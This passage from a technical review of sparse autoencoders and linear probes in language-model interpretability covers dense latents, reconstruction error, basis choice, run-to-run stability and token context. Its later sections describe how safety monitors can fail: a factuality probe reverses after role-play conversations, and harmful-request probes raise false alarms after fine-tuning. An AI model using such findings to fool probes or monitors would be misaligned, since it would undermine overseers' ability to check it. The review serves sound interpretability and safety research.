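They noticed that dense latents tend to come in antipodal pairs, whose dictionary vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose a model stores a quantity that varies along a line and is positive on some tokens and negative on others. Since the entries of a code can't be negative, the SAE needs one latent for each half of the line. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative entries, which supports this explanation.

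To find out whether training creates the dense latents, Sun and colleagues took an SAE from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. So the dense latents come from something in the first subspace, but the test can't establish what. Many sparse features that share a few directions could produce much the same result.

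The case for truly dense features therefore rests on finding out what the latents do. Several classes have fairly clear functions:

- Position: some latents track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Entropy: one pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing a latent from this pair changes that uncertainty. The change is much smaller if the researchers hold the model's final rescaling step fixed, which suggests how the mechanism works.
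- Parts of speech: some latents in early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in".
- First letters: some latents in the last layer promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

These classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others may be noisy sums of sparse features.

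Position is a counterexample to the strong form of the sparsity assumption, that every feature is rarely active. Every token has a position, and a model needs it to predict when a sentence will end. The weaker form, that few features are active on any one token, could still be true, since a model could have a few features that are often active and many that rarely are.

But a small number of dense latents can make up a large share of the active ones. At layer 25, the 21 dense latents for first letters were a fifth of all the dense latents, so there were about 105 in total. If each is active on 10–50% of tokens, then between 10 and 50 of them are active on a typical token, which is a lot for an SAE with an L0 of about 60. The last layers have more dense latents than the middle ones, so this is close to the worst case. An SAE that treated dense and rare features separately, with a sparsity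 limit only on the rare ones, would fit these numbers better than one with a uniform penalty.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Dense structure may also help explain why SAEs never reconstruct activations completely. The error falls as researchers add latents, but it seems to level off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

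This error is partly predictable from the activation, so it isn't just random noise. A linear probe predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. A single matrix applied to the activation predicted 15–72% of the variance of the error vector itself, depending on the SAE. There must therefore be whole subspaces that the SAEs mostly fail to reconstruct.

The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, so it probably includes features that a larger SAE would learn. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the remaining error stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different widths when L0 was fixed, but shrank when L0 rose. A better method of computing the codes hardly reduced it. When separate SAEs were trained on the two parts, the remaining error was reconstructed less well than the predictable part. Both parts worsened the model's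 next-token predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

We would expect this if activations contain something denser than a few features at a time, which an SAE can't capture by adding latents while the limit on active ones stays the same. But the SAE's encoder could also be the cause. It is nonlinear, so its mistakes can be a nonlinear function of the activation even if the model stores everything as sparse directions. Engels and colleagues found that the SAE's output predicts half of the variance of the nonlinear error, and they warn that this is partly true by construction. The leftover error is a reason to doubt that activations consist only of sparse features, but we can't tell from it what the rest consists of.

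### Sparse codes as a source of hypotheses

Some researchers accept most of these criticisms and still defend SAEs. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) separates tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept from tasks in which the researcher is trying to find it. If a team wants to detect or steer a concept it can name and has labelled examples, simpler methods often do as well or better. If it wants to find unexpected concepts that bias a model's outputs, it can't label examples in advance, but an SAE can suggest candidates.

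Absorption and hedging matter less for this purpose. A "starts with S" latent that misses "short" is a poor detector, but it still suggests that the model represents first letters, and the team can then collect labels and train a probe. Similarly, a team worried that its truth probe relies on familiar wording could use an SAE to look for other properties that differ between its true and false statements, then test each one directly.

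The defence works as long as a later test doesn't depend on the SAE being right. It doesn't justify concluding that a model lacks a concept because the SAE has no latent for it. SAEs also tend to miss particular kinds of concept, since the sparsity penalty works against those that are active on most tokens or spread over many directions. A team that takes all its hypotheses from SAEs would probably overlook the same kinds of concept every time.

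## Is there one right set of axes for describing a model?

A list of numbers describes a point only relative to a set of axes, called a basis. The point one step to the right of the origin has coordinates (1, 0) on the usual axes. Turning both axes clockwise by 45 degrees changes its coordinates to about (0.71, 0.71), although the point hasn't moved. A researcher who looks for meaning in single coordinates, or who labels the dictionary vectors of an SAE one by one, assumes that some axes describe the model better than others. How reasonable this assumption is depends on where in the network the researcher looks.

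### Where the architecture marks out axes

Every part of a transformer reads from the residual stream by multiplying the activation by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the result of another multiplication. Suppose somebody rotates every activation x to Qx, where the matrix Q performs the rotation and Qᵀ undoes it. They also replace every reading matrix W with WQᵀ and every writing matrix V with QV. Then

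(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx

so each part receives exactly the numbers it received before, and the model's output is the same. The two models have different weights and different residual-stream coordinates, but no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect the hundredth coordinate of the residual stream to mean more than a random direction.

The neurons inside an MLP are different, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees first, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changed the result, so the neurons' axes matter to the computation. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

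Architectural details can complicate this. Layer normalisation divides an activation by its length, which treats all directions alike, but some versions first subtract the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. Image models are a clearer exception. The blog post *Residual Streams* points out that their blocks apply a ReLU immediately before adding to the stream, which gives the stream a privileged basis.

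Training can also favour some axes over others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reported that residual-stream coordinates in trained language models are not arbitrary, contrary to the theory. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained a small language model with a simpler algorithm that lacks this adjustment, and the effect disappeared. Some coordinates are therefore unusually large because of how Adam works, so their size is not evidence that they stand for concepts.

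### How a sparsity penalty picks axes

The architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes, so an SAE's axes have to come from its sparsity penalty. Reconstruction error can't determine them. If a dictionary D and a code z reconstruct an activation, then so do DB and B⁻¹z for any invertible matrix B, because (DB)(B⁻¹z) = Dz.

The L1 penalty breaks this tie. A code of (1, 0) costs 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the code for the same point is (0.71, 0.71), which costs about 1.41, even though its length is still 1. If half the activations lie along one line and half along a perpendicular one, the cheapest axes are those two lines. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that the only remaining ways to mix the latents without ever changing the penalty are to reorder them and flip their signs. (Codes without negative entries rule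 out the flips.)

However, the penalty can favour one set of axes only if the data are distributed differently along different axes. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, every rotation of the dictionary has the same average penalty, so the random starting weights determine which one training finds. Even without an exact tie, quite different dictionaries could have almost the same loss.

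### Neurons as the units

Neurons are attractive units because their axes come with the model, so finding them doesn't require training another network. Researchers moved away from them because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) gives this reason for turning to sparse autoencoders.

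Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reopened the question in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by asking how many units account for one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, the choice between a singular and a plural verb. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated each unit's contribution, kept the highest-scoring units and fixed all the others at their average values. If the model still prefers the right verb, the kept units are sufficient. They also did the reverse, fixing the kept units and checking that the preference disappeared. A set of about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and the same number of SAE latents did no better.

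Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output coordinates instead of its neurons. The MLP's second matrix mixes the neurons together to produce the output, and no nonlinearity acts on the output coordinates separately. Circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons, as expected if only the neurons have a privileged basis. A better method of scoring contributions closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAEs.

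Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores on this example and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. Suppressing the ones related to Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

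These experiments show that a few neurons can control an answer, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that helps choose "are" could do something unrelated in a text about chemistry without affecting the results. The 23 labelled neurons are also a favourable selection. Neurons look like good units for tracing what a model does on a particular input, and they avoid the reconstruction error that comes with an SAE. It is still doubtful that they provide a vocabulary of concepts that holds across all inputs.

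### SAEs of different sizes

SAE researchers have often hoped for more than a convenient description of the model. One unstated assumption in SAE papers, according to Lin and Liu, is that the dictionary matches the model's true features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

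"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are complete by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method it calls stitching. The SAEs were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. If adding a latent from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768 improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented the latent's information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

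Latents tended to improve the reconstruction if their dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller SAE. This was true of 657 of the 1,536 latents, or 43%. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE has no similar latent, and its error is 22% higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it isn't, compared with 13% higher for the larger SAE.

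GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so 768 latents are predictably too few. But the researchers found new latents at each step up to 12,288, and again when they compared two much larger SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. An SAE of any of the smaller sizes will therefore miss something that the next larger one would capture.

Larger SAEs add missing concepts, but they also combine existing ones, such as "blue" and "square" into "blue square", because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two.

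To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of the first. It rebuilt each vector from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

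The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence against atomic units than it seems. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the dictionary vectors, so much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from its parts may be in the other 45%. A model could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with "scientist" because the two occur together, just as words that occurred together had overlapping directions in the network trained on Wikipedia text. The meta-SAE would break that direction into parts too. The experiment shows that many dictionary vectors have a shorter, interpretable description, but it can't establish which description the model uses.

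### The same SAE trained twice

If the dictionary reflects the model, training the same SAE again from different random weights should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK SAEs that saw the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary vectors. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

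By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a good label doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

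Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, replied that better training choices can make SAEs much more consistent. Their best TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached a consistency of 0.80. This is the average similarity of matched vectors, so it isn't comparable with a 30% share of latents. A rougher comparison is that 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which is a looser standard than 0.7. Consistency also varied with how often latents were active, averaging 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. The lower consistency of rare latents is a difficulty for safety work, where the concept of interest may be rare.

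Song and colleagues also appeal to a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose every activation is exactly a sum of at most k dictionary vectors, and two different codes of this kind never produce the same activation. Then a suitable set of

k × (number of ways to choose k latents)²

examples determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its vectors. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, the formula gives about 36 million billion examples even if k is only 2, and they trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples can be enough in practice, since their small simulations recovered the dictionary almost perfectly with far fewer than the formula requires. But real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

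The type of SAE matters a great deal. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared them with other types. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. These are some of their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
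|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The L1 SAEs were the most stable, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose, but Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent. Part of the difference may come from very rare latents. Standard L1 SAEs have more of these, which lowers the SAEs' average in Song and colleagues' measure.

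Allowing more active latents can make TopK SAEs much less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of latents on Pythia 70M recurred in all three runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. Most latents were almost never active at k = 256, but even among the rest only about 16% recurred.

More training data makes SAE latents more stable, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Low reconstruction error is therefore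 poor evidence that the dictionary has stabilized. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Those unstable latents were active less often than stable ones and mattered less to reconstruction, but they were not just noise, because their dictionary vectors occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. SAEs found the other 80 nearly every time. They also found the plane, but each run divided it along different axes. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, because the region had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance.

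These results don't support the idea that an SAE's axes are arbitrary. About half the TopK latents on GPT-2 reappeared in almost every run, while very few did when the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. But a stable latent can still be wrong, because feature absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the SAE's starting weights are. Every run could therefore produce the same "starts with S" latent with the same gap.

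### Probes, steering vectors and angles

Perhaps no set of axes is right, and researchers should make only claims that hold whichever axes are used. Yao and colleagues work out what this would require. Their argument uses the mathematics of symmetry groups, but a change of units shows the main idea. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the length of a piece of cloth by 100 and divides its price per unit of length by 100, so the total cost stays the same.

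When activations are rescaled, a steering vector changes like a length, and a probe's weights change inversely, like a price per unit of length. Suppose a steering vector is (1, 0) and a probe has weights (1, 1). Adding the vector raises the probe's reading by 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. Now double the first coordinate of every activation. The steering vector becomes (2, 0), and the probe's weights must become (0.5, 1) to keep its readings the same. Adding the vector still raises the reading by 1, but the cosine similarity between the vector and the weights falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

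Researchers often compare probes with steering vectors by cosine similarity, since both have the same number of coordinates. This requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The usual rule treats the coordinate axes as perpendicular and a step of 1 along each as equally long. Rotating the axes or rescaling them all equally preserves cosine similarity, but stretching only some of them doesn't. A team that wants to know how much a steering vector affects a probe can report the change in the probe's reading, which doesn't require an inner product.

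Similar problems arise with a vector's length. Yao and colleagues point out that Arditi and colleagues used their refusal vector in two ways. Arditi's team added the vector to activations, which makes its length matter, and also removed the part of each activation that lies along it, for which only its direction matters. Both experiments worked, but they support somewhat different claims about a "refusal direction".

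Using ordinary angles has some justification in the residual stream, because the model's own normalisation step measures length by the usual rule, so stretching some coordinates would generally change what the model computes. This justification doesn't hold inside an attention head. The head turns each token into two shorter vectors, a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. For a query of (2, 3) and keys of (1, 0) and (1, 1), the scores are 2 and 5. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and divide that of every query by 10, the query becomes (0.2, 3) and the keys become (10, 0) and (10, 1). The scores are still 2 and 5, but the angle between the keys shrinks from 45 degrees to about 6.

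A change to the weights can produce this stretching without affecting any output, so what the model computes doesn't determine the angle between two keys. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates by an amount that depends on the token's position. Both coordinates in a pair must then stretch equally, but different pairs can still stretch by different amounts, so the angles between keys remain arbitrary.

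KeyDiff saves memory by discarding some of the keys a model has stored, and it chooses which to discard by the cosine similarity between them. Those similarities can differ between two models with identical outputs, so the models could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they propose measuring how much the attention scores would change, averaged over the model's actual queries, if one key replaced another. This measure is the same for both models.

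One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in those weights are facts about the deployed model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want to see the same angles in other training runs before anyone draws a general conclusion. The objection seems right for a team that monitors a single model, since a detector based on angles only has to work on the weights in use. But it doesn't justify explaining a head's attention by the angles between its keys, because the head would attend to the same tokens if those angles were different.

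## Can each token be interpreted on its own, and does a feature keep its meaning?

Researchers usually train an SAE on single activations from many texts, in shuffled order. In "the old man the boat", for example, the SAE receives the activation at "boat" without the activations at the earlier tokens. This can work because attention has already moved information from those tokens into the activation at "boat". But this training method assumes that neighbouring tokens add no further information about which features are active at a given token.

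Researchers who label a direction also have to assume that it means the same thing wherever they use it. A team might train a truth probe on single questions and then run it forty turns into a conversation, or on the next version of the model. Even if the probe can read each token separately, its label could be wrong in the new setting.

### The prior over tokens

For a text of T tokens, the SAE loss is a sum with one term per token:

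loss = Σₜ (‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ))

On the Bayesian reading of the loss, a sum of penalties becomes a product of probabilities:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The codes of different tokens are therefore independent under this prior. A latent for France is no more likely to be active on this token if it was active on the last ten. The prior's factor for each token also has the same form, so the number of active latents (L0) has the same distribution at the first token and the thousandth. Lubana and colleagues prove both results for ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs.

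A constant distribution is a weaker assumption than a constant number, so a JumpReLU SAE could still use more latents late in a text. Because the prior treats tokens as independent, the loss doesn't reward the SAE for making the codes of neighbouring tokens agree. Neighbouring tokens can still have similar codes, since similar activations often produce them.

### How activations change along a text

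Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To measure the dimension at a given position, they took the activations at that position in many texts, scaled them to length one, and computed

dimension = 1 / (average squared dot product between activations from different texts)

If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average is 1/k and the dimension is k. The measured dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when the positions within each text were shuffled.

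They take this as evidence that later activations contain more concepts, but the measure compares texts with each other, so it can't quite establish that. If every activation contained exactly one of k features, and different texts had different ones, the dimension would still be k, although L0 would be 1. The rise could therefore mean that texts become more distinct from each other as they go on. A longer context probably gives the model more to keep track of, but this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

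They also projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of it in Gemma 2 2B and 12% in Llama 3.1 8B. It isn't spread evenly, so activations from an unrelated text would capture more than that. The result is good evidence that activations are not independent of each other, but weaker evidence that the context predicts the next activation, because the projection uses that activation to choose its weights.

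### How a small budget separates neighbours

If activations contain more concepts than an SAE's budget allows, very similar activations can get completely different codes. Suppose the activations in some region vary in two directions, and two of these activations are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). An SAE with one latent per axis and k = 2 can use both latents, so the codes match the activations and are just as similar to each other.

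With k = 1, each latent can reconstruct only points along one line from the origin. To keep the error low, the SAE needs separate latents for slightly different angles, so these two points may well use different ones. If they do, their codes have a cosine similarity of 0, even though the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

Lubana and colleagues prove a general version. A fixed set of k latents can reconstruct only a flat region of k dimensions. If activations near some point vary in more than k dimensions and the SAE still reconstructs them accurately, some neighbouring activations must use different sets of latents. The proof depends on accurate reconstruction, but real SAEs often leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained, so they can ignore some of the variation instead of using different latents.

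### Splitting an activation into old and new

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into a part that the context explains and a part that is new:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

An attention layer computes the predictable code pₜ as a weighted average over earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current token. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel code nₜ from the part of the activation that pₜ doesn't capture. The sparsity limit applies only to nₜ, so a topic that has been relevant for a hundred tokens doesn't count toward it at each one.

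The method explained 73% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE (72%, 79% and 75%). A version trained with only the predictable part explained 29–40%, so context alone is far from enough to reconstruct the activations.

To find out what each code captures, they split the activations for a story into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with about equal energy. They then compared each part with the codes, using a similarity score that is 1 if two representations fully agree about which tokens resemble each other:

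| Code | Similarity to the slow part | Similarity to the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The 0.75 for the predictable code is partly a result of the design, because an average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly. The SAE rows are more informative and suggest that SAE codes mostly follow what changes from one token to the next.

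For 50 short stories with clearly separate events, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while SAE codes had low similarity even within an event. When Lubana and colleagues clustered SAE codes, the clusters mostly consisted of repeated words such as "and".

They also tested garden-path sentences, which readers misread at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until "the boat" shows that it is a verb. They compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous ones, such as "The sailors man the boat", by measuring how similar the codes for the subject, verb and object were. These similarities were almost the same for both kinds of sentence in the predictable code but differed greatly in SAE codes. Clustering the predictable codes also grouped the words according to the correct reading. However, a code that averages over earlier tokens will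 be less sensitive to a one-word change regardless of grammar, so the stable similarities are weak evidence about parsing.

Their best test was whether the codes could change the model's predictions. They arranged nine words in a grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk through it, from which the model learned which words were neighbours. The predictable code reproduced the grid's layout. Substituting a word's predictable code made the model predict that word's neighbours for four of the nine words, while substituting SAE codes didn't work for any of them.

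Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that Temporal Feature Analysis still assumes that the novel codes of different tokens are independent. It also didn't work well in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. They suggest that late layers may discard context no longer needed to predict the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs could suit those layers better.

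### Other assumptions about time

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that high-level features, such as the topic, stay nearly constant from one token to the next, while low-level ones, such as the part of speech, can change. They reserve a fifth of the latents for high-level features. These latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves as well as they can. An extra term in the loss rewards them for resembling the code of the previous token more than codes from other texts. (A reward for similarity alone could be satisfied by latents that never change.)

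On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK, and its high-level latents changed more smoothly than those of a Matryoshka SAE. But the features it finds depend on which tokens the loss compares. On Pythia 160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one. Probes on the latents then became 11 percentage points better at identifying which exam question a token came from, but 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech.

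Concepts may also not vary smoothly across tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) argues that SAE latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions, and proposes training on the average activation of a whole span. This avoids assuming smoothness, but the average doesn't show where in the span a concept appeared. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) similarly replaces single tokens with chunks of text.

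*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE that carries a state from token to token and learns how long each feature should last. Its budget is 20 latents per token, but about 400–500 features are active in its state. If that many features do stay relevant for a while, an ordinary SAE with the same budget has to leave most of them out at every token.

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that one such extra objective, a reward for consistency, competes with reconstruction for the limited number of active latents, so the researcher has to trade one off against the other.

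### The same direction later in a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a "factuality" direction keeps its meaning. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe learned to separate right from wrong answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then computed

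margin = Σ (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

over a set of questions. The margin is negative if wrong answers mostly score as more factual than right ones.

In the first experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Within three turns, the margin on general questions became negative. This probe may have learned which answer the model should give rather than which answer is true, since the two normally coincide. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on data that also included opposite-day examples, labelled by what was true.

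They used the second probe while replaying two conversations written in advance. In one, an AI discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin on general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin on questions about each conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

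| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about AI consciousness.

The direction still separated right from wrong answers to general questions, which suggests that its meaning had not simply reversed. It may always have meant something like "true according to the role the model is playing", which would be the same as "true" until the role changes. Two further experiments support this explanation. When two AI characters argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, although the story was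 just as false as the talk of chakras. Lampinen and colleagues also favour an explanation in terms of roles. If they are right, the feature may have been stable but mislabelled, though a lie detector built on it would fail whether the meaning changed or the label was wrong.

The flips were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and almost absent at 4 billion. This could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may use long contexts less.

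Steering provides more direct evidence that a direction's effect can depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. The same direction pushed it towards "No" on questions about chakras after the chakra conversation, but kept its usual effect after the consciousness conversation. Each conversation needs its own set of questions, so they tested only a few, and nobody knows how often such reversals happen in ordinary use.

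### The same direction after further training

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model, so the old and new versions begin with the same coordinates. Two models trained separately from scratch don't share coordinates, because the architecture doesn't fix the axes of the residual stream. Moving a probe between them requires a translation from one set of coordinates to the other, and *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) studies how to learn one from unlabelled text.

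Within one family of models, probes can transfer without adjustment. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts used the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

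The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes hardly got worse. Their AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A probe can still work after the direction between the classes turns, because it responds only to movement along its own weights. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the direction turns by 30 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5). The gap between the classes' average scores shrinks by only 13%, so most unsafe prompts still rank above most safe ones. Directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. The angle between an old and a new direction is therefore a poor guide to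 whether a probe still works.

But AUC depends only on the ranking, and a filter also needs a threshold. On the base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29–42% of requests that sound harmful but aren't. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38–68%. A team that reused a probe after checking only its AUC could get far more false alarms.

Researchers also reuse SAEs in this way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o and used it to study fine-tuned versions. Tsatsos reviews earlier tests of such transfers. Kissane and colleagues (2024) replaced a layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral 7B with an SAE's reconstructions. An SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's next-word performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself.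 On an early Gemma model, however, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

An SAE can also score well on average while losing information about specific directions. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs for a base Gemma model affected the chat model's predictions about as much as SAEs with extra training on chat data. But the base SAEs' reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.86 with the original (an angle of about 31 degrees), compared with 0.98 (about 11 degrees) for the SAEs with extra training.

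In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied base SAEs to fine-tuned models and found that latents can remain useful while activating on different inputs. They suggest that tracking such shifts may explain fine-tuning better than searching for entirely new features.

Sparsity penalties can also mislead a search for features that chat-tuning added. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one shared set of latents for two models, here a base model and its chat-tuned version, with a separate dictionary vector for each model. If a latent's base vector has a length near zero, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that the base model may contain the same information, represented by a different combination of latents. The L1 penalty increases with the length of both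 vectors, so training can shrink the base vector to zero even if the concept isn't new. To check, researchers can test how well the latent's chat vector helps reconstruct the base model's activations.

A probe that works well may still miss a change in how the model uses what it represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them in reverse. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′ (the gap between the two classes relative to their spread) by 0.34.

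To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations between versions of two models whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage of training. From the middle layers onwards, copying activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change, but copying them at the text itself did not. Post-training had the opposite effect on a task that involved judging whether negated statements were true. Probes could detect whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training taught them to use that information.

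## Is a behaviour computed in a few separable parts of the network?

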